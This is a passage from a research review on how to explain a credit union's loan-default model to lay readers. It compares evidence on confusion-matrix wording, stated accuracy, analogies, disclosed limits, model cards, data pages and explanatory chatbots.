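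In a 1995 study, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. People found the right answer 16% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used counts of people. More than half of the answers were still wrong with counts, so the page should state the answer and not leave readers to work it out.

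The third wording has a weakness too, because "half" may make readers think the model is only guessing. Of the 1,760 loans the model didn't flag, only 80 (one in 22) defaulted, so a flagged loan was 11 times as likely to default. The page needs to include that comparison.

It also needs the date of the test, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many borrowers default. If only 5% of next year's borrowers default, and the forest catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of those who repay, about 60 in every 187 flags (32%) will be correct.

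### How people read tables and charts of results

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied whether lay people can read a table like the credit union's. Their example was a program that labels criminal defendants as at high or low risk of reoffending. They first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 others, using the standard version of the table, which has headings such as "false positive" and "true negative".

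Nearly everyone struggled with these terms. They didn't know whether "positive" meant that the program had labelled someone high-risk or that the person had in fact reoffended. About half of those surveyed also had trouble telling which way to read the table. One respondent thought that whoever "chose to present the data this way should be fired".

The researchers then tested five versions online with 483 people who had never seen a confusion matrix. One was the standard table. The other four used everyday labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended", and showed the same information as a table, a bar chart, a tree diagram or a flow chart. Participants answered 11 questions about the results for two groups of defendants, with a bonus for right answers.

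| Version | Right answers (of 11) | "Easy to understand" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Table with everyday labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Tree diagram | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Flow chart | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Everyday labels made the biggest difference, and they cost nothing. Of the three charts, only the flow chart did significantly better overall than the relabelled table, by 0.7 of a question. That difference was barely significant, and the researchers tested three charts, so it may be partly luck. People didn't find the flow chart easier than the table, perhaps because they had seen fewer flow charts.

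The everyday labels helped people look up numbers and predict what the program would do with a new defendant. They didn't reliably help with the four questions that involved comparing the groups or calculating percentages. Two of those questions were about percentages that people may confuse when they read the credit union's second wording: the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labelled high-risk, and the share of people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. So the credit union should print its table with everyday labels and write the percentages out underneath.

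Colour can also mislead. In a small design study from the same year, researchers drew a bar for each of several programs that predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. A longer bar meant that the program was more confident, and a deeper colour meant that it had been more accurate in the past. Green meant "rise" and red meant "fall". Some of the 79 people who gave feedback thought red meant that the program was bad, so they tended to discount strong advice to avoid a stock.

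The researchers replaced the colours with simple marks and stated the advice directly. The 73 people who gave feedback on the new version understood both the accuracy and the confidence. The redesign changed several things at once, so the colours may not have been the only problem. Still, if the credit union prints "default" in red and "repay" in green, some members may think the red numbers are the model's mistakes.

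### Stated accuracy and experience

Readers who understand an accuracy figure may still not use it, particularly once they have seen the model at work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants read about real speed dates and guessed whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

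The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told the others nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions. After judging 20 dates, participants saw how often they and the model had been right so far. The model's figure was always 80%. Participants then judged 20 more dates.

Before that screen, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read no figure. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made little difference. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. After the screen, it explained 1.4%. Paying people for right answers had no effect.

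The other two experiments varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates. In the second, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. When it then got only 55% of the dates right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect, but when it got them all right, people who had read the higher figure continued to follow it more. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%. The stated figure then had an effect even after the model performed poorly, but the accuracy people had seen also had an effect, whichever figure they had read.

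Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the effect of a model's confidence in each prediction alongside its stated and observed accuracy. Confidence influenced how accurate people thought the model was, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed the model.

Loan officers don't get a feedback screen after 20 decisions, as Yin and colleagues' participants did. They stay in the position those participants were in before the feedback, when the stated figure matters most and they can't check it. The credit union could have officers judge past flagged applications and then show them what happened. Twenty applications would be too few. If half of all flags are right, a batch of 20 will often contain as few as seven right ones or as many as 13, and an officer who got a bad batch might start ignoring the model.

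Stating that a model has low accuracy may not make people cautious. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people used a model to help them tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Telling them the model's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Trust fell when the researchers also explained the percentage as a number of right answers out of a total, and a stated accuracy of 50% then had almost the same effect as no statement. People may have taken the figure as a sign that someone had tested the model properly.

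In a later experiment on the same task, by contrast, Lai and colleagues found that neither an accuracy statement nor written guidelines significantly raised trust, and that people trusted the model's right predictions more than its wrong ones. The effect of giving only a percentage is therefore uncertain, but "half of our flags were right" is the safer wording in either case.

### Analogies for accuracy

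If percentages mean little to people, comparing them with something familiar might help. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. They asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the same figure with an analogy to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid or the punctuality of French trains.

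Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the system. People who read an analogy made fewer correct decisions (48%) than those who read only the figure (55%) or only the advice (54%). All three groups would have done better by accepting the advice every time, since it was right in seven of the ten cases.

The researchers suspect that people understood the figure but overestimated their own ability. In a pilot test, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the decisions right. The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so ordinary applications would be easier. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three analogies, which again failed to help them follow the system's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

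Participants' comments suggest why analogies fail. Some had never taken a French train, and others distrusted weather forecasts and transferred that distrust to the system. People who knew the subject of an analogy found it more useful and said they understood the system better, but they did not make better decisions.

The comparisons were also inexact. A vaccine that is 75% effective prevents three quarters of the cases that would otherwise occur, which is not the same as being right three times out of four, and a late train isn't a wrong prediction. An analogy for the credit union's forest would also have to cover two kinds of mistake, which a single percentage can't. A smoke alarm might work, since people know that alarms go off for burnt toast and sometimes miss a fire. But most households have many false alarms for every fire, while half of the credit union's flags are right, so the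 page would still need the numbers.

### Telling readers where the model fails

An overall figure hides differences between groups. Of the 2,000 test loans, 100 came from the branch that once lent carelessly. Its staff now lend as carefully as staff at other branches, and 90 of the 100 borrowers repaid.

| | Good payers wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Careless branch | 18 of 90 (20%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
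| All other branches | 102 of 1,710 (6%) | 114 of 216 (53%) |

This table is more useful to an officer than any overall percentage. Three out of four flags from the branch are wrong, so the officer should look for other evidence before refusing someone there, and an applicant there has good reason to ask for a review. The branch had only 24 flags, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the credit union should repeat the comparison as more loans come due.

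*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested statements of this kind, which it calls behaviour descriptions. They tell users how well a system does on a particular group of cases, but not why. In three experiments with 225 people in total, participants used a system to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions raised the combined accuracy of people and system. People corrected the system's errors in the groups that the descriptions covered, and relied on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

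A vaguer warning had less effect in a study of skin checks. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the UK to rate 15 predictions from a system that checks photographs of moles for melanoma. Before they began, four groups saw either no example predictions, two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

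Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. People who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but the pattern was inconsistent. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how readily people already trusted AI. Participants' ratings didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases.

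Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they read beforehand, but their figures probably overstate the gap. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. These sets explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's ratings were from the system's real performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. But the researchers mostly measured that distance from the system's performance in each set, so it would have differed between sets even if everyone had given the same rating. For the ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions 5.4%.

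A likely reason the warning did so little is that participants couldn't apply it. A participant looking at one photograph couldn't tell whether a slightly brighter version would have produced a different result. In the earlier experiments, people could see whether the case in front of them belonged to the group described. Readers can apply the credit union's warning about the branch because every application form names the branch, but they couldn't apply a warning that "unusual combinations of facts" cause mistakes.

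### When admitting a fault raises trust

Disclosing a weakness can make a page more persuasive. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested two versions of a radio talk on American soldiers. Both argued that the war against Japan would be long, but only one also mentioned arguments against this view. The two versions were about equally persuasive overall, but the one with opposing arguments worked better on men who initially disagreed and on those who had finished high school.

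Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many later experiments in 1999. Messages that raised an objection and answered it persuaded people more than one-sided messages did. Messages that left the objection unanswered generally persuaded them less, except in advertising, where mentioning a fault made advertisers more credible without making their messages less persuasive. A common explanation is that readers expect sellers to hide faults, so an admission makes a seller's other claims more believable.

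Advertisers can choose which fault to admit. In 1992, Cornelia Pechmann found that admitting an ice cream was high in calories helped convince people that it tasted rich, because they expected the two to go together. The admission on the loan page that "Nobody can read all 500 trees" might work in the same way, since some members may take it to mean that the model is very sophisticated.

The credit union's manager could use this deliberately. Listing as disadvantages that the forest is hard to inspect and takes a few seconds to run makes the page look candid, and readers may then be more inclined to believe the advantages beside them. But nothing in the list would help an officer spot a wrong flag. If officers come to trust every flag more, including those from the careless branch, over-reliance rises even though everything on the page is true.

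None of this research was about machine-learning models, so applying it to the loan page is a guess. The closest evidence from AI is the finding that a stated accuracy of 50% raised trust, which is consistent with the other research. But in the experiment with charts of biased models, people who noticed the bias trusted the model less. The difference may be that a serious fault gives people a reason to doubt the results, while a harmless one mainly improves their opinion of whoever admitted it.

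The credit union can test which effect its disclosure has by giving officers past flags from the careless branch and from other branches, and showing only half of the officers the sentence about the careless branch. If the sentence works, officers who read it will reject more of the wrong flags from that branch and treat flags from other branches as before. If they follow all the flags more often, the sentence has only increased their trust by making the credit union seem honest.

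### How often real documentation states limits

Published model documentation varies a lot in how much information it gives about limits. Most of the evidence comes from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on the site, then read 18 cards for popular ones. A keyword search found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18 cards, while 17 contained sample code.

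A card with only a section on intended use would count towards the 12, so fewer than 12 may have stated limits. Sections on intended use or limits are probably also less common on the whole site than in the sample. The typical card in the sample had over 1,000 words, compared with roughly 450 to 480 for popular models generally and 230 to 240 for unpopular ones, and a short card has less room for warnings. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on the same site and found that the limitations section was among those developers most often left empty.

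*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) closely examines ten cards, five from a group that earlier studies had recommended and five from the models trending on the site in early 2025. All ten described the model's data, training or test results. Four of the five recommended cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five trending cards. The cards rarely explained what makes a model more or less accurate, although the original proposal for model cards has a section for this. With ten cards, these counts are only a rough indication.

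Developers write these cards mainly for other developers, who can run their own tests if a card leaves something out. An applicant can't test the credit union's model, so a missing limit matters more on a page for lay readers. Counting sections doesn't measure whether the limits in them are useful. A keyword search would find a card with the heading "Limitations" and the sentence "This model may make mistakes", but might miss the credit union's line "Three out of four flags from this branch were wrong".

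## Complete formats compared: cards, reports, interactive pages and chat

Researchers have mostly tested plain descriptions, worked examples and statements of limits separately. They don't seem to have tested a page that combines these with optional links, or the effect of removing the parts of such a page one at a time. The nearest evidence comes from studies of similar formats: short cards, longer reports, interactive pages and chatbots.

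The effect of a whole page can't be found by adding up the effects of its parts. The *Titanic* example may help only readers who have already read the plain description, and the list of disadvantages may correct a wrong idea that readers took from the example. Each part also makes the page longer, so some readers may leave before they reach the part they need.

### The missing experiment

The credit union could write 16 versions of its page, one for each combination of the four parts. The longest would be the full page. The shortest would say only that a model is involved and that applicants can ask for a review, and every other version would include that notice too. People with no training in machine learning would each read one version, chosen at random, and then close it. The experiment would measure:

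- comprehension, with a quiz in which half the questions concern things the page leaves open
- over-reliance and under-reliance, by showing participants 20 past applications with the model's output, some of it wrong
- appeals, by asking participants to imagine a refusal, mistaken in some cases, and decide whether to request a review
- perceived understanding and trust, to see whether they follow the other results.

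To measure the worked example's effect, the researchers would compare the eight versions that include it with the eight that don't. They could test every other part on the same people. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest difference that matters, each side needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how much they vary between people). Suppose quiz scores have a standard deviation of two questions, and the credit union cares about a part only if it adds at least 0.6 of a question. Then *d* is 0.3, and each side needs about 178 people, or 356 in total.

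It is harder to test whether the example helps more when the plain description is also there, because that is a difference between two differences. Detecting one of the same size takes four times as many people, 1,424 in total or 89 for each version. Paying them £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would come to about £5,700, so cost is not the reason the experiment is missing.

Paid participants usually read to the end, so the credit union would also need a trial on its real website. It could show half its visitors the full page and the other half a version without one part. It could then use its regular re-examination of refused applications to identify applicants who were wrongly refused, and compare how many in each group asked for a review.

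Existing studies of complete formats mostly recorded opinions, and none of the formats has the same four parts as an explanation page.

| Format | Description of the model | Worked example | Stated limits | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation page | In plain language | A familiar case, such as the *Titanic* | Yes | Optional links |
| Model card | Technical summary | Rarely | Sometimes | Links to papers and code |
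| Interactive model card | Short summary | Readers type in their own cases | Warnings beside the results | Sections that unfold |
| Impact assessment card | Purpose, data and accuracy | None | Risks, and what the company does about them | Link to a full report |
| Training-data page | Covers the data only | None | Known problems with the data | Answers that unfold |
| Chat | On request | On request | On request | On request |

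### Model cards and their successors

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 as a short document with set headings for the model's details, intended use, training data, test results, ethical considerations and limits. According to Google's *Model Cards* site, the company has since adapted its cards to newer systems, such as a text-to-image system.

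A card for the credit union's forest might read, "Random forest classifier, 500 trees. Precision 0.50, recall 0.60, false positive rate 0.067." The last three figures come from the test on 2,000 loans. To use them, a loan officer would have to know that precision is the share of flagged loans that defaulted and recall is the share of defaults that the model flagged.

One solution is to rewrite the card's technical description in plain language, as Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) do in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*. They accept that the result has too little detail for AI researchers, but think it gives policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions. They also argue that cards give too little information about where training data came from.

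*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts either a shorter or a longer model card. People found the longer card harder to understand, but the shorter one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, perhaps because readers wondered what it left out.

Another solution is to let readers interact with the page. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues first showed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and ethics a standard card and early sketches of an interactive one. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand the standard card or know what to do with it. They also complained that it had too much text to skim.

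The researchers then built a working version for a model that rates sentences as positive or negative. This version resembles an explanation page more than the other formats do. It opens with a bulleted summary, and technical details appear only when the reader unfolds them. Charts show how well the model does overall and on sentences that mention particular groups, such as women or veterans, with a warning when a group is too small for a reliable figure. Readers can type in a sentence, see the model's rating and record that they disagree with it.

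Crisan and colleagues showed 20 analysts the standard card and then the interactive one in hour-long interviews. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four thought it contained too much. Analysts preferred it to the standard card with or without its interactive features, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the clearer wording and layout. This helps the credit union, because rewriting a page costs much less than building an interactive tool.

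The comparison favoured the interactive card because everyone saw it second, after a demonstration, whereas they had explored the standard card on their own. There was no quiz, so the analysts may only have felt they understood more. They also weren't typical lay readers. The researchers excluded people with university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science, but 11 of the 20 rated their skills in the field as advanced or expert, and one worked as a machine learning developer.

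One of the experts objected that interactive features make a card more subjective, and wanted them to look different from the standard facts. At a credit union, for example, a member who types in three invented applications and sees the model predict repayment each time may conclude that the model is generous, even though the sample was tiny and the member chose it. A credit union that offers such a tool should show the model's test results next to it.

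In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer interactive format on ten novices and ten machine learning experts. Their software lets people train models without programming, then draws three charts. One ranks the inputs by importance, another shows how the prediction changes with one input, and the third breaks down a single prediction. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each task, such as producing a chart and analysing it. Seeing the charts one after another or all together made no significant difference to satisfaction, but only ten people saw each arrangement.

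Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts and to trust the system more, although the difference in satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. Experts wanted more detail, and may have been less satisfied because they noticed what the explanations left out. Nobody checked whether the novices had read the charts correctly, so the data can't support Abarca and colleagues' conclusion that novices benefit from simple, visual explanations that build trust.

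### A card against a full report

The best evidence on the public's use of a complete document comes from Bogucka and colleagues. They condensed impact assessments, which are reports on the benefits and risks of one use of an AI system, into a one-page card. The card lists the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, the data it uses and its accuracy. It also pairs each risk with what the company does about it and gives a contact for complaints. A scannable code links to the full report, so the card has two layers, like the UK's two-tier transparency standard.

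The experiment had 235 participants: 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race, 65 AI developers, and 65 people who check that companies follow the rules. Each person used the card for one system and a full report for the other. One system let supermarket customers pay by facial recognition, and the other read number plates in the supermarket's car park. The researchers asked members of the public to email the company, either to thank it for the system or to ask for the system's removal, and to give reasons. Two of the researchers marked each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

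| Results for the 105 members of the public | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Arguments in the email | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Time to read and write | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred this format | 30% | 70% |

The card helped people write better emails in less time. The emails were still mediocre, and the card's ease-of-use score of 63 was below the average of about 68 for products rated on the same questionnaire.

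The developers' average mark rose from 2.2 to 3.5 and the compliance experts' from 2.3 to 3.6. Both gains were somewhat larger than the public's, but only 58% of each professional group preferred the card, a smaller share than among the public.

The marks probably exaggerate how much the card helped people understand. The markers looked for risks, ways of reducing them, and a clear recommendation, and the card lists the first two in a table. Someone who copied a line from each row could get a good mark without understanding the system. The markers had also helped to design the card. Writing an email is still a realistic test, because refused applicants have to write something similar. A card that makes the relevant facts easy to find helps them do that, even if they learn little about the model.

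Some participants found the card too simple, and one member of the public complained that its boxes were filled in but not explained. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports. The credit union could put a card at the top of its page as a summary, with a one-sentence explanation beside each entry.

The shortest format is a label, like the energy rating on a fridge. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 practitioners a label that gave an image-recognition model an overall grade and coloured symbols for accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use. The practitioners also saw a research paper, a model card, a fact sheet, a blog post and technical documentation. All except the fact sheet described the same model. People liked how quickly they could take in the label, but several also wanted the longer documents.

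They also misread it. Some didn't know how the separate results produced the overall grade, and one thought "robustness" meant the model rarely made things up, when it referred to how well the model handled deliberately altered images. No participant was a complete novice, and people with less experience would probably have more trouble. A single grade would be especially unsuitable for the credit union's forest, because a "B" can't show that the model misses 40% of defaults and that half its flags are wrong.

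### Pages about the training data

Explanation pages usually describe the training data in one sentence, but Anik and Bunt (2021) built a whole page about it in *Data-Centric Explanations*. The page has five headings: how people collected the data, whom it describes, what it is suitable for, its known problems, and general information. Each heading expands to show questions and answers, such as how many cases the data contains and who labelled them.

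Nine of the 17 people interviewed had not known that machine learning systems can be unfair. Three thought the answers were too shallow, so Anik and Bunt lengthened most of them. They also dropped questions about who had created, paid for and maintained the data, which people understood but didn't find useful.

They then recruited 27 people: nine experts, who had some experience of machine learning, such as a course; eight people with a background in computing or engineering but not machine learning; and ten beginners with neither. Each read pages about four imaginary systems. The pages for a system that advises on bail and one that reads facial expressions had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and lopsided demographics. The pages for a system that assesses university applicants and one that recognises speakers described fairly balanced data.

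| Typical (median) rating | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |

People trusted the systems with bad data less, which looks like calibrated trust, but the same two systems always had the bad data, so what the systems were for could also explain the difference. Many people would be more uneasy about a computer that advises on bail than about one that recognises voices, whatever the data looked like. Swapping the data between systems for half the participants would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the system's purpose. The interviews offer some support for Anik and Bunt's reading, because 22 of the 27 said that what the pages contained affected their trust, and some pointed out particular biases. The other five had more trust in the systems simply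 because somebody had published a page.

Experts and beginners gave similar ratings of trust, fairness and usefulness. None of the differences were significant, but with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could have missed fairly large ones. The groups differed more in the interviews. Four of the nine experts thought that untrained people would find the pages hard to follow, but none of the beginners agreed. All but one participant, who cited a language difficulty, called the pages easy to understand. Anik (2020), in a thesis also titled *Data-Centric Explanations*, adds that participants didn't find the amount of content overwhelming but thought the pages could be more streamlined.

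Anik and Bunt suggest that specialists may underestimate lay readers. But the study didn't test anyone's understanding, so the experts could also have been right that beginners would misunderstand more than they realised. Three experts said they couldn't judge whether a system was fair without knowing how it reached its decisions, while beginners rarely asked for more information. Beginners may not know what is missing, so the credit union can't rely on their requests to decide what its page should contain.

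The headings that people found most useful suit the loan page. Two thirds of participants named the demographic information as the most influential, and some experts looked for people like themselves in it. One said that if only 1% of the applicants in the data came from India, an Indian applicant would have reason to doubt the result. Self-employed applicants would have a similar reason for doubt when they read that only 40 of the credit union's 10,000 records are for self-employed borrowers.

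### Chat instead of a page

A chatbot can answer whatever the reader wants to know. The experiments on chat compared it with a page to measure how much this helps.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people looked at pictures that programs had sorted into categories such as "Siamese cat", with the regions that influenced each program highlighted. For each of five pictures, they had to choose which of three programs would be most accurate on new pictures. All three programs gave the same answers, so people could judge them only by whether the highlighted regions covered something relevant, such as the cat, or the background.

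Everyone then got a page that described the program and the highlighting method. Half also had a text conversation with a human expert they believed was an AI system, a set-up called a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. The other half spent 15 minutes with the page alone, about as long as the average conversation. Then everyone repeated the test.

| Right choices of program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
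| Simpler highlighting, page and conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Simpler highlighting, page only | 81% | 79% |
| Harder highlighting, page and conversation | 38% | 53% |
| Harder highlighting, page only | 37% | 40% |

The conversation clearly helped, and it raised trust in the explanations and people's ratings of their own understanding. Rereading did almost nothing, and those readers came to think the explanations slightly less useful. A timer that kept them on a page they had finished may have frustrated them. A human expert is a high standard, so the result shows what good answers could achieve rather than what a chatbot would.

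Some of the same researchers later replaced the expert with software. In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people did a similar test with four highlighting methods. A third chatted with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model from 2023, and another third with a version the researchers had trained further on conversations about such explanations, after filtering out statements that looked false. The rest read alone for 15 minutes. The results below are averaged over the four methods.

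| | Right choices, before and after | Own rating of understanding (1–7), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Specially trained chatbot | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 |

Only five people tried each combination of chatbot and highlighting method, so the results for any single method mean little. But the specially trained chatbot did best with all four methods.

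The researchers also had three people check a sample of 60 answers. The checkers judged 72% of the general-purpose chatbot's answers and 83% of the trained one's to be factually correct. Participants asked about nine questions each, so a typical user would have received two or three wrong answers from the general-purpose chatbot, or one or two from the trained one. People who used the general-purpose chatbot had no easy way to tell which answers were wrong, and they still rated their understanding 0.8 points higher afterwards.

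Both studies added chat to a page and neither tested chat alone, so they are better evidence for adding a chat box to the credit union's page than for replacing the page with chat. The pages in the experiments were also brief descriptions of a technical method, and readers had no way to find out more. A page that answered common questions might have closed part of the gap.

### What chat gains and what it loses

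Chat is most useful for questions that a page cannot answer in advance, as the 2025 study shows. Of its 358 questions, 87 were about basic ideas, such as what accuracy is, and 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what its colours meant. A page could answer many of these in advance, because other readers will ask them too. The remaining 103 went beyond these topics, such as how the program would treat a picture with part of the animal hidden, and no page can cover all such questions. An applicant who wonders how the loan model treats income from two part-time jobs might get an answer from a chatbot in seconds instead of having to telephone.

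On the other hand, every reader of a page gets the same text, which the credit union has checked. Anybody can notice a mistake in it, and the credit union can correct it for everyone. A chatbot's mistake reaches one person in private, and the credit union may never learn of it. Today's chatbots make far fewer mistakes about general subjects than LLaVA-1.5, but they can't know a lender's own facts unless the lender supplies them. In the credit union's test, its assistant answered 186 of 200 questions correctly. If mistakes are equally likely on every question, about half of members who ask nine questions will get at least one wrong answer.

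One of the more serious mistakes that the 2025 researchers filtered out was the chatbot's reply that an explanation method had no limitations. If the credit union's assistant said this about the loan model, it would contradict the stated limits, the most important part of the page.

Chat also depends on readers asking the right question. Applicants who don't know about the careless branch won't ask about it, just as they wouldn't open a closed panel to read about it. Even the Explanation Navigator responds only to questions that people have already asked.

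If someone complains, the credit union can give a regulator or court the page exactly as an applicant saw it on a given date. To do the same for chat, it would have to store every conversation, which may include details of people's debts and health, and explain why two applicants with the same question received different answers.

The credit union could keep the page, with its error rates and the branch warning at the top, and add a chat box underneath. The assistant would answer questions about the loan model only from the page and the linked reports, and show the passage it used so that readers can check the answer. If neither source has an answer, it would pass the question to an employee. Every month, someone could read the most common questions and add the answers to the page, where people who never open the chat will also see them.

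This design limits the assistant, so a member who asks something unusual will often have to wait for an employee. An experiment could also test whether the checked answers are worth the delay. The credit union could show 178 people the full page alone and another 178 the page with the chat box, then measure whether chat improves quiz scores and decisions about whether to ask for a review, and count how many wrong answers people received.
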